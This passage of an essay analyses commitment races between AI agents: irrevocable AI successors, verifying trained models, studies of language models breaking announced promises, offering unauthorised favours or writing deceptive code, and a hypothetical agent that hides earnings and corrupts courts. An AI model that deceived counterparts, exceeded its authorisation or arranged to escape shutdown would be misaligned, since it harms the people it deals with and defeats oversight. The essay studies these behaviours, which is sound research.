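In 2026, DiGiovanni considered two further reasons for optimism. The first is that AIs could learn to predict each other from past behaviour. But most of that behaviour would come from less important dealings, and each AI would have changed its beliefs about the others since then, so it would be hard to know how an opponent would act in a negotiation with far higher stakes. The second is that rational agents could predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni expects this to work only within groups of agents that think alike in fairly specific ways, and there may be several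 such groups.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that the ability to read each other's programs may make aggressive commitments more attractive, because opponents will find them more credible. The ability therefore doesn't guarantee successful bargaining. In the 60 percent example, faster verification would shorten the period in which the AIs could clash by accident, but it would also make a successor more valuable to whichever AI committed first.

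None of this shows that conflict is likely. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but objects to treating that outcome as guaranteed.

### An argument that superintelligence can easily solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no real hurry to commit. It deals mainly with superintelligences that are too far apart to communicate and instead learn about each other by running simulations. Such an AI can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate the other AI until it has finished. The other AI can do the same, so neither can win by announcing an ultimatum early.

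The two AIs might still choose demands that add up to more than the whole. The essay proposes a penalty that grows with the overlap, so that a small misjudgement does not destroy everything. Suppose both demand 51 percent of a pie. They start with half each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent. Each then destroys a further half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. This second penalty shrinks both shares, which increases the penalty again, until each is left with 47 percent. The second penalty is meant to deter an AI from demanding 70 percent in the hope that the other has asked for only 30. Without it, an AI that guessed wrong would still end up with 49 percent.

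Under the same rule, two demands for 60 percent would leave each AI with 20 percent instead of nothing. This would help two AIs that had misjudged each other, but it would also make locking in less risky. With the earlier payoffs, an AI would gain by locking in whenever the other's chance of doing so was below one in three, rather than one in five. In equilibrium they would clash 11 percent of the time and each would expect about 46.7, down from 48 when a clash destroyed everything. The essay assumes that superintelligences would predict each other well enough to keep their demands close to half.

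The author soon became less confident, because an AI might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately and come under that opponent's influence before committing. In a note dated 13 April, the author estimated a 75 percent chance that the solution would work. By 16 April the author had found a possibly fatal flaw involving agents so simple and rigid that nobody can negotiate with them, called "rocks with ultimatums" in the discussion.

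An AI that commits to refusing unfair demands will lose out when it meets such a rock. It could therefore make an exception and give in to any rock that committed without knowing about the exception. This rewards only agents that could not have been counting on it. But if enough AIs make the exception, the agents that do best are those that turn themselves into rocks before thinking about how others will respond. That brings back the pressure to commit early, which the essay set out to remove.

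Two AIs in contact could also design a single successor together to enforce their agreement. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep its word. They would still have to agree on the terms, and could race to commit themselves before the design work began. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a joint successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values whatever happens, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. DiGiovanni's preferred remedy, a safe Pareto improvement, would leave both demands unchanged and make the resulting conflict less destructive.

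## Whether an AI successor can be made irrevocable and believed

DiGiovanni's example assumes that an AI can lock in a successor and that the other side can eventually verify it, but both are doubtful with real AI systems. In the $10 split, the successor must keep insisting on $9 after the target refuses, it must be impossible for anyone to stop or replace it, and the target needs good evidence of both. A builder could achieve one of these without the others. For example, a language model that nobody can stop or replace might still settle for $5 because its training inclined it to compromise. A simple program might reliably insist on $9, but only until its builder switches it off.

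### Whether the successor would follow its instructions

A smart contract does what its code specifies, but a language model's actions depend on how it interprets its instructions at the time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents that work across organisations, calls this the "specification-execution gap". A company may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how its agent interprets it.

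The successor doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The target gets $1 by accepting. If it refuses, it gets $5 when the successor backs down and nothing when the successor holds out. Refusing is therefore better only if the successor backs down more than one time in five.

Language models often break their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games. They assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do, then let it choose its action in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, mostly to their own advantage. In most of these cases, their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

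A model might take an announcement more seriously if it had written the announcement itself. Shi, Zhang and colleagues followed up with *When Agents Lie* (2026), in which groups of five agents made private plans, announced their intentions and then acted, over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7 percent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. It did so only 15.3 percent of the time in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent. A builder therefore can't assume that a model with a good record in one kind of negotiation will keep its word in another.

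Nobody had ordered these models to keep their word, but a builder would give a successor that order. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) found that instructions make a large difference. Its agents negotiated a catering contract and carried it out over several simulated weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled. When their partner cooperated, the agents still broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of episodes. When the researchers told them not to, or gave them incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. If a successor abandoned its $9 demand that rarely, the target should still take the $1. The comparison is rough, though, because the agents broke their contracts for extra profit, while a successor would back down to avoid getting nothing.

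People are not obviously more reliable than AI agents at keeping deals. In the strategy game that *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) used, AI agents kept 70.2 percent of their deals and human players kept 65.4 percent.

A successor could also go wrong by adding to its instructions. *Trilemma* (2026) studied AI agents that negotiated on behalf of employees. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour that the employee had not authorised, such as taking over some work later. An agent that makes such offers would not suit a builder that wants a rigid negotiator. Sajja and Zimmermann's agents had the opposite fault when they wrote contracts. They left out clauses for unexpected events unless someone prompted them. An agent that drafted the Baron's order to the Acolyte might likewise have failed to cover the possibility of a vase breaking.

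Threats of real harm raise a further problem because the successor may not carry them out. A model trained to avoid causing harm might openly refuse a ruinous order, or accept it and then quietly fail to follow it.

If the model did not disclose its objections, the builder would be bluffing without knowing it. That might suit the builder as long as the target believed the threat, but a target that suspected the model would not carry it out would have reason to call the bluff. The $9 demand is less exposed to this problem because the successor only has to withhold its agreement.

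### Whether anyone could still stop it

An AI successor runs on computers, and whoever owns them, whether the builder or a hosting company, can switch it off. A court or government may also be able to order a shutdown. Even a builder that can't reach the successor might send another agent with authority to accept $5.

Leskelä points out that even if the target can inspect the successor completely, the builder may have changed something elsewhere before the inspection. The target might read every line of the successor's code and find no way to recall it, but the builder could already have arranged for a separate program to cut the successor's power if the target is still refusing a minute before the deadline. The commitment would then be worthless, even though everything the builder had told the target about the successor was true.

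Even a sincere builder would have trouble proving that no such helper exists. The helper might not even work for the builder, since anyone who would suffer from the deadlock has a reason to intervene, and a ruinous threat gives many people that reason.

Together, these doubts can be enough to make the target refuse, even if neither would be enough alone. Suppose the target sees a 10 percent chance that the successor will back down by itself and a separate 10 percent chance that someone will stop it and settle for $5. The chance that at least one happens is 19 percent, so the target should accept the $1, but only barely. If both chances are 11 percent, it should refuse.

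An October 2026 experiment shows how much it can matter to AI agents that a commitment is final. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade with each other. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted the product. Once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer almost nothing for it, and the seller would still do better to accept than to keep a useless product.

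One way to protect the seller is to give the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000, with no sale if the buyer declines. The buyer will pay that price for the adapted product but not for the ordinary one, so a seller who adapts it makes $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will do so, and the seller should not invest in adapting the product. Yao and colleagues compared their agents with people who had played a game with the same structure in an earlier laboratory study.

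| | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **Option that the buyer can renegotiate** | 67.2% | 0% |
| **Option that the buyer cannot renegotiate** | 90.9% | 100% |

People gave some weight to a contract that the buyer could escape, perhaps because it affected what each side felt entitled to, but the AI agents gave it none. The results were the same when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. When they lowered the option price so that the buyer would purchase even the ordinary product, no seller paid to adapt it, so the agents were not simply investing whenever they saw a binding option.

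A builder facing such a target would gain nothing from a successor it could easily recall. However, the games were one-off encounters with clear rules. The agents knew which contracts were final, which may be the hardest thing to find out in a real negotiation.

### What a target could check

A target can check a program of a few lines by reading it. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would be elegant enough in design to check each other this way. Today's systems are large networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set in training. A target could have a complete copy of the weights and still be unable to tell from them what the network would do after a refusal. Leskelä suggests that AIs with different designs and training might understand each other even less well than people do, since people share an evolutionary history.

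More capable AIs might redesign themselves to be easier for others to interpret, especially if doing so won them better deals. Leskelä therefore expects that AIs may be poor at making commitments at first, despite exceeding people in other ways, and become good at it later.

Someone who writes code for others to read may write it to mislead them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Before each new round, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous one. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote programs that seemed meant mainly to mislead the reader, which the other agents rarely did. The agents told to deceive did not score much better as a result.

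Since a target can't read a trained network, it might run a copy. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the forum version of Leskelä's essay, proposed that two AIs exchange copies and test them in imaginary scenarios, including chances to betray the other. To check the $9 demand, the target could refuse the copy's offer many times and see whether it ever settles for less. But the copy might recognise the test and behave differently from how the successor would in a real negotiation. Sharing a copy is also risky for the builder, because the target can search for an argument that makes the successor give in.

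The target would also have to know that the successor it tested is the one it now faces. Hardware attestation can help. A chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The target has to trust the manufacturer, and the statement identifies the network but does not show how it will behave. It also covers only that chip, so it would not reveal a helper elsewhere or a person ready to turn the chip off.

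Another commenter was more hopeful. He had thought checking an AI's network was of little use, because the AI could modify itself or build a successor afterward. He came to think a check might be enough in some situations if the AI bound itself to use that network, for instance through a blockchain.

If the parties can't check each other, an arbitrator could do it for them. Leskelä considers one with far more computing power than its clients, which they might build together so that none of them could secretly bias it. Nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be to understand its clients. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of a worm and still mostly cannot explain its behaviour. The second commenter replied that biologists know which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas anyone with an artificial network's weights can run the network. The arbitrator would also have to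 grow along with its clients, and the deals it made possible would have to be worth more than the resources it used.

A third party may also have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of auctioneers, who can exploit what they learn from bidders. A less demanding alternative is to pass trust along a chain. If one AI trusts a second because they share components, and the second trusts a third because they have worked together, the first and third may be able to deal with each other through the second.

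A long record of keeping promises is another kind of evidence, but it is weak when the stakes rise, because an AI that planned to cheat in its most important negotiation would have good reason to be honest until then. One commenter replied that if small acts of honesty proved so little, fewer dishonest agents would bother with them, which would make those acts better evidence again.

Most of these checks require effort from the target, which makes them better suited to promises than to threats. Two parties that want a deal will both accept an inspection, but the target of a threat gains nothing by helping to prove that the threat is real and can refuse to inspect. As Leskelä notes, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

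The exception is a device so simple that anyone can see what it will do. Such devices are well suited to destruction, but they can't handle complicated terms or unforeseen events, so the most credible successors are also the most likely to carry out a threat by mistake.

### Experiments with automated nuclear threats

The nearest real example of such a device is a Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain that once someone had activated it, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to a junior official in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

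Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Russia has made no comparable promise, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their experiments.

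In one study, British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should join the intervention.

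| | Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | 800 members of the public | about 12 percentage points higher with automation | higher with automation |
| **February 2024** | about 1,060 members of the public | higher with automation | no significant difference |
| **October 2024** | 117 members of parliament | about 39 percent in both versions | about 9 percentage points higher with automation |

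In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 percentage points. The second study used weaker wording, which left out that a computer would make the final decision. The members of parliament read both versions in random order and did not rate an accident as significantly more likely with automation.

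The parliamentary result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable, because the politicians were more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. If the second explanation is right, a committed successor can help the target's leaders back down by giving them an excuse.

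The experiments also skipped verification, the hardest step for a real builder. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, so the results measure what automation adds once the target has verified it. Schwartz and Horowitz concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that verification would be extremely difficult. A state would not share the program's code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation gives an advantage, states also have an incentive to pretend they have it.

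They argue that a doubtful claim could still work. In the $10 split, the target gives in only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the successor will hold out. But if a nuclear strike would be a thousand times worse for the target than giving in, an added risk of just over 0.1 percent makes standing firm the worse choice. This may explain why a small increase in uncertainty swayed some members of parliament. It did not sway most participants, though. In the first study, between 42 and 47 percent still supported military action, whichever version they had read.

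### How language models respond to final offers and threats

The sellers that Yao and colleagues studied were close to ideal targets for a committed successor. When a buyer could name a final price, it almost always offered $1,000 or less, and sometimes nothing, for a product worth at least $10,000 to it. The sellers accepted every time, whereas people in the ultimatum game often reject very low offers. An AI that reasons like these sellers would accept the remaining $1 from a successor demanding $9, which would give anyone who knew this a reason to send such a successor.

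In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose to make concessions or withdraw. The few threats that worked came from players who had already shown that they would follow through.

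The rules of the two experiments probably explain much of the difference. In the trading game, an offer was final and refusing it gained nothing. In Payne's crises, no player could bind itself, so the models that refused to yield faced opponents that could still change course. A threat was only a statement of intent, both sides moved at the same time, and the threatened side could respond by escalating.

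Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, but the evidence is thin. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Credibility was just as high between two copies of GPT-5.2, but their game lasted 40 turns and stayed far milder. The two Gemini players had little credibility and used nuclear weapons on the first turn. With only one game for each pair, differences between the models could account for the whole pattern.

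The games show how misleading a model's record can be. In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that opponents took advantage of it, and it won none of those games. When it faced a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75 percent of the games. A target that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it would act as a deadline approached.

AI targets may also disagree about what counts as a commitment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues put different models in one group, and some treated public announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A successor's announcement might therefore persuade one model and have no effect on another.

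No AI in these experiments built a committed successor to gain leverage without being asked, but most of the experiments gave the models no opportunity to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's models wrote programs because the game required it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiated contracts because that was their task, and did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Payne's models chose from a fixed list of actions that did not include building anything. The unauthorised favours in *Trilemma* come closest, since those agents tried to bind someone else on their own initiative, but they were making promises, few of them conditional.

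People might commission such successors instead, although they don't always use delegates to drive a harder bargain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through agents they had programmed, because choosing a strategy in advance kept them from reacting emotionally during the game. It also notes that other studies found more selfishness and cheating when people delegated.

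### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Some legal thinkers propose that developers build "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Supporters want this partly so that companies and states can make agreements about advanced AI and trust each other's agents to keep them.

A law-following Acolyte would be a poor tool for blackmail. Threatening to publish someone's love letters unless she hands over a vase is a crime in many countries, so the agent would refuse to take part. It could still insist on $9 in the $10 split, because hard bargaining is usually legal. Requiring the agent to follow the law would also offer little protection against a government whose own laws authorise the threat.

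Even a lawful commitment could be revocable, because the parties to a contract can generally release each other from it. If the commitment rested on a contract between the builder and the target, they could cancel it after a refusal, and a law-following successor would have to respect the cancellation. A legislature or court might also release the successor.

For treaties and other agreements, the attraction is that a party could not use a successor to escape its obligations. Suppose two companies agree to adopt common safety measures and share the profits from advanced AI. The first worries that the second will tell its AI to maximise shareholder value. That AI might create another agent that earns money in secret and sends cheques directly to the second company's shareholders, bypassing the company so that the first cannot claim its share. It might also corrupt the courts that would hear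 the dispute.

Under the proposal, each company would promise to use only law-following agents for advanced work and would instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would examine the agents and how the companies had developed them. If a term was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading. In a legal dispute, each company could use only AIs that were equally available to the other, since a much better AI lawyer might win a weak case.

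These terms would not remove the need to verify what a trained model will do. A company could hide an agent from the inspector, and a state might change its law after signing. Schwartz and Horowitz face the same difficulty with their proposed treaty against automated nuclear launch. They think compliance might be impossible to verify, but still favour a treaty because a public, legally binding promise would give states more to lose by building such a system.

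## Accepting an unfair fixed demand only some of the time

A target that can't inspect a successor, stop it or get a law passed against it can still decide in advance how to respond. In the $10 split, always accepting the remaining $1 makes the successor worth sending, while always refusing leaves the target with nothing whenever a successor arrives anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to the commitment race is for the target to accept an unfair demand some of the time, but too rarely for the builder to profit from making it. The AI safety writer Mikhail Samin extended the idea to threats and other games in 2024.

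### Deriving the rule

Suppose the target thinks $5 each is fair. If the builder demands *D* dollars and the target accepts with probability *p*, the builder averages *p* × *D*. The target keeps this average below $5 by setting *p* just under 5/*D*, so it accepts a demand for $6 just under five times in six and a demand for $9 just under five times in nine.

| Builder's demand | Target accepts just under | Target's average under the rule | Target's gain if it always accepts |
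|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| **$7** | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| **$8** | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| **$9** | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

In every row the builder averages slightly less than the $5 it could have had by asking for half, so it gains nothing by sending the successor.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article from an online encyclopaedia, gives a formula in which the target accepts a demand of *D* dollars with probability (5/*D*)^1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the builder's average payoff falls slightly as its demand rises, to about $4.99 for a demand of $6 and $4.97 for $9.

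### Why the target gives up money

Once the successor is in place, the target averages $0.56 by following the rule, when it could take $1. Under causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, an act's value depends only on what it will cause. The builder has already sent the successor and nothing the target does can change that, so under this theory the target should take the $1.

Yudkowsky and others have developed alternatives called logical decision theories. An agent that follows one chooses the policy that does best given that others may have predicted it. The builder decided whether to send the successor by predicting how the target would respond. If the target's way of deciding leads it to take the $1, builders will keep sending successors. If it leads the target to follow the rule, builders who understand this will ask for $5.

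*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, applies this reasoning to a committed program. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, Fiona, unless Fiona pays $1,000. Once the program is running, only Fiona can stop it. Publication would cost her $1 million. In one version of the case, Fiona always faces blackmail if she is the kind of agent that pays, so she always loses $1,000. If she is the kind that refuses, she faces blackmail only 0.09 percent of the time and loses $900 on average. She therefore refuses, even after she receives the demand. If refusers faced blackmail more than 0.1 percent of the time, she would do better to pay.

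*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this approach policy selection, and updateless agents use it too. If an agent that uses causal decision theory knew that someone was about to steal its source code and might use it for blackmail, it would also pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a similar point, that such an agent can adopt a useful policy by committing to it beforehand. The theories differ when the agent has made no commitment and the demand has already arrived. Parfit would say that it can be rational to become a target that follows the rule, but irrational to turn down the $1.

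Whether the rule pays depends on how many builders adapt to it. Suppose some builders demand $9 from everyone, and the rest adapt by demanding it only when they expect to profit. A target that always accepts gets $1 from each builder. A target that follows the rule gets $5 from each builder that adapts and about $0.56 from each of the others, so it does better if more than one builder in ten adapts.

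### When two honest parties disagree

Refusing every unfair demand would deter builders more strongly, because they would get nothing instead of a few cents less than $5. But as Arbital points out, two agents who refused anything below their own idea of a fair share would end up with nothing even if one thought the fair amount was $5 and the other $4.99. Under the rule, a target offered $4.99 accepts about 998 times in 1,000. Yudkowsky explains, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, that the aim is to limit the losses from honest disagreement, not to punish greed.

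Suppose two AIs have earned $10 together. The builder believes it deserves $6 because it supplied more of the computing power, while the target believes they should share equally. If the builder's successor demands $6 and the target refuses all unfair demands, they lose the whole $10. Under the rule, the target accepts about five times in six, so the builder averages just under $5 and the target about $3.33.

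Suppose the target makes the offer instead and proposes $5 each. By the builder's standard, the target deserves only $4. If the builder also follows the rule, it will accept just under four times in five, so each side will average just under $4. Neither side gains by insisting on its own standard, but both lose much less than they would by refusing outright.

The builder has to follow the rule too, or the target can use it to extort money by exaggerating its fair share. Suppose the target claims that its fair share is $7 and accepts larger demands from the builder only often enough to keep the builder's average below $3. A builder that does whatever pays best will settle for $3. But if the builder follows the rule, it will agree to give up $7 with a probability below 4/7, so the target will average less than $4.

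### How people respond to low offers

People playing the ultimatum game reject unfair offers more often than the rule does. According to figures that Arbital cites, they accept $4 out of $10 79 percent of the time, close to the rule's 83 percent, but accept $1 only 20 percent of the time, so a proposer who demanded $9 would average $1.80. People accept $2 far more often when they know that the proposer could not have offered more, which suggests that they care about how the offer came about as well as its size.

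Their harshness may be sensible if proposers can't tell who is easy to exploit. In Arbital's example, most people accept a $3 offer 70 percent of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. If more than one person in 14 accepts it 90 percent of the time, the proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

The same problem affects a target facing a successor. Under Arbital's formula, a demand for $9 falls, on average, only three cents short of being profitable. If the builder can't tell targets apart, sending the successor becomes profitable once one target in 137 always accepts. If one in ten always accepts, the others would have to lower their acceptance rate from 56 percent to just under 51 percent to deter the builder. If more than five in nine always accept, the builder profits even if all the others always refuse. A single target that becomes stricter will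 hardly change the builder's calculation unless the builder can recognise that target.

### The $9 rock

Another argument against logical decision theories involves a rock with "$9" painted on it. Suppose two players each name an amount of money. Each gets the amount they named if the total is $10 or less, and nothing otherwise. An agent that does whatever pays best against the rock will name $1, so the rock gets $9. Two copies of that agent playing each other can average at most $5 each, so the agent seems to have a reason to send a rock in its place.

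A target that follows the rule removes this reason by naming $1 just under five times in nine, so that the rock averages less than $5. But this has no effect on a rock that is already there, and the target would have earned more against it by always naming $1.

No policy can be best against every opponent. An agent that always yields to the rock does worse against other such agents than the rock would, and an agent that sometimes holds out does worse against the rock than one that always yields. Following the rule is a bet that most rocks are there because someone expected them to win, and would not be there if they lost. So Arbital applies the rule to a robot that someone designed to demand $9, but not to a field that produces a disappointing harvest.

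### What has been proved

If the builder knows the rule, cares only about its average winnings and gets nothing after a refusal, it follows from simple arithmetic that $5 is its best demand. The arithmetic doesn't explain why $5 should be the fair amount. If both parties treated $7 for the builder as fair, a rule based on $7 would be just as stable. Similarly, Tennenholtz's readable programs could support either an even split or a very uneven one.

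Some waste appears unavoidable. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and remove the parties' incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response, hoping to keep the waste small.

Yudkowsky described an older version of the idea in 2013. In that version, an agent accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* makes this precise by having each player specify the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. It proves that if these sets meet a continuity condition, at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone and can't be improved for one player without harming another.

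One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff drop below 0.8 by 0.1 for every unit by which its own falls short of 1.1. The best outcome they both accept is for each to cooperate about 77 percent of the time and get about 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of the payoff from full cooperation but avoid a complete breakdown.

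The proof takes each player's idea of exploitation as given and does not show that rational agents would adopt the procedure. No one has derived the probabilistic rule from a logical decision theory, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2024, so the claim that sufficiently rational agents would follow it is still an informal argument. He added that causal decision theory has a similar gap, because it cannot justify playing a Nash equilibrium without first assuming that the other player will.

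### Estimating the builder's payoffs

To apply the rule, the target has to know what the builder gains from success and loses from failure. Suppose the builder can earn $2 elsewhere if the target refuses. A target that doesn't know this will accept the $9 demand almost five times in nine, and the builder will average about $5.89. To keep the average below $5, the target would have to accept less than three times in seven.

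Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the builder's payoffs to refuse. A target with partial knowledge can accept with a probability low enough to make the demand unprofitable under every plausible estimate of those payoffs. Both responses protect against exploitation, but they also bring back the frequent breakdowns that the rule was supposed to avoid.

The payoffs matter even more for threats of harm. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Samin treats a coin toss over who swerves as the fair outcome, worth an average of 2 to each driver. Against an opponent committed to going straight, the target should swerve about 97 percent of the time, which keeps the opponent's average below 2. The target then loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved and 100 if it never did.

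A small chance of a crash is enough here because a crash would be terrible for both drivers. If the committed driver lost only 1 in a crash, the target would have to hold out more than half the time to make the commitment unprofitable, and would lose over 50 on average. The rule therefore hurts the target most against builders that can do great harm while losing little themselves.

Outside simple games, even rough estimates can be difficult. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses Muslim voters in Michigan who planned to oppose Kamala Harris in 2024 because of her support for Israel. Yudkowsky suggested that a fair change of policy might lose her half as much support among other voters as it gained her among Muslims. If she offered less, Muslims could vote for her with a probability that reduced her gain. They would have had to estimate how each policy affected her chances of winning,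 and Harris would have had to understand their strategy. Alexander also worried that a threat to withdraw a third of a group's votes might have no more influence than a threat from a group a third of the size.

### Making the random choice credible

The target must also convince the builder that it will choose at random and abide by the result. Zollman (2020) concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that it is hard to justify random choice without accepting some difficult consequences. Game theorists usually defend randomising on the grounds that the player is indifferent between the options, but a target facing the $9 demand isn't indifferent, because it loses $1 each time it refuses.

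The target will therefore be tempted to draw again when the first draw comes up "refuse". If the builder expects the target to allow itself one more draw, it will put the chance of acceptance at 80 percent instead of 56 and expect to average about $7.22. A believer in logical decision theory can reply that a target that understands the rule won't draw again, because doing so would make the successor profitable. But this deters the builder only if the builder believes that the target reasons this way.

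The target could instead bind itself with a program that makes one publicly verifiable random draw and carries out the result. The target would then be a builder too, with the same difficulty of proving in time that nobody can override its committed successor.

### Builders that do not adapt

The rule can limit the damage when the parties have different standards of fairness, but one side may not want that. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* illustrates this with two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, that could use a procedure like Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal. Each would offer a series of compromises, every one worse for both sides than the last, until their offers met. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is a damaging conflict. The procedure would make conflict less damaging, and Friendly might then demand more, so Clippy refuses to take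 part.

Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joined. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than checking a demand Friendly has made. DiGiovanni favours safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives reasons to doubt that all highly capable AIs will converge on the rule. Even agents with the same decision theory may model a negotiation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a method that works well against one group may work badly against another.

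A builder could also punish targets for following the rule. Suppose its successor reads the target's program and imposes an extra $20 loss on any target that isn't certain to accept the $9 demand. If the target keeps to the rule, the builder still averages less than $5, so it gains nothing by adding the punishment. But the target loses about $19.44 on average against such a successor. If all the stubborn builders used this punishment, following the rule would be better than always accepting only if about 84 percent of builders adapted to it, instead of 10 percent without the punishment.

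If the target made an exception for punishments this severe, builders would have a reason to threaten them.

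## Refusing a threat because of who built the agent that makes it

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a target still accepts a $9 demand more than half the time. A stricter defence is to refuse whenever someone built the agent to exploit targets like this one. The target then has to tell such an agent apart from an ordinary obstacle. Readers raised this difficulty when Samin published his version of the rule.

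### The boulder and the minion

Samin had advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, and refusing when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Wei Dai replied that this can't be right for every stone, because a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or a charging animal that is too dumb to predict what drivers do. If people who refuse threats still make way for boulders and animals, an agent that wants them to make way has a reason to look like a boulder or an animal, and to avoid thinking about its targets in any detail.

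Another commenter added that the agent can send a boulder instead of changing itself. The boulder is a minion who presents the offer and has no authority to discuss terms. The commenter's example was customer service staff who keep their jobs by sending unhappy customers away with nothing and never passing a call to a manager.

Samin answered that one should swerve if doing so doesn't lead to more boulders. But nobody should swerve for a boulder that someone created, or turned into, because they expected people to swerve, whether they had this particular target in mind or targets in general. A third commenter reached the same view by considering the builder, arguing that if some agent benefits when the target gives in, the target is really dealing with that agent, however inert the thing it sent.

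### Testing where the agent came from

A target can turn Samin's answer into a test by asking whether this agent would exist, in this form, if everyone knew that targets like itself never give in. If so, the target should take the agent's existence as given and do whatever works out best. If not, the target should refuse.

A landslide is easy to classify because it would have come down whatever anyone's policy was, so the target should get out of the way. A successor that can accept only $9 of the $10 is almost as easy to classify. Its builder would have bargained directly if it had expected the target to refuse, so the target should turn down the remaining $1.

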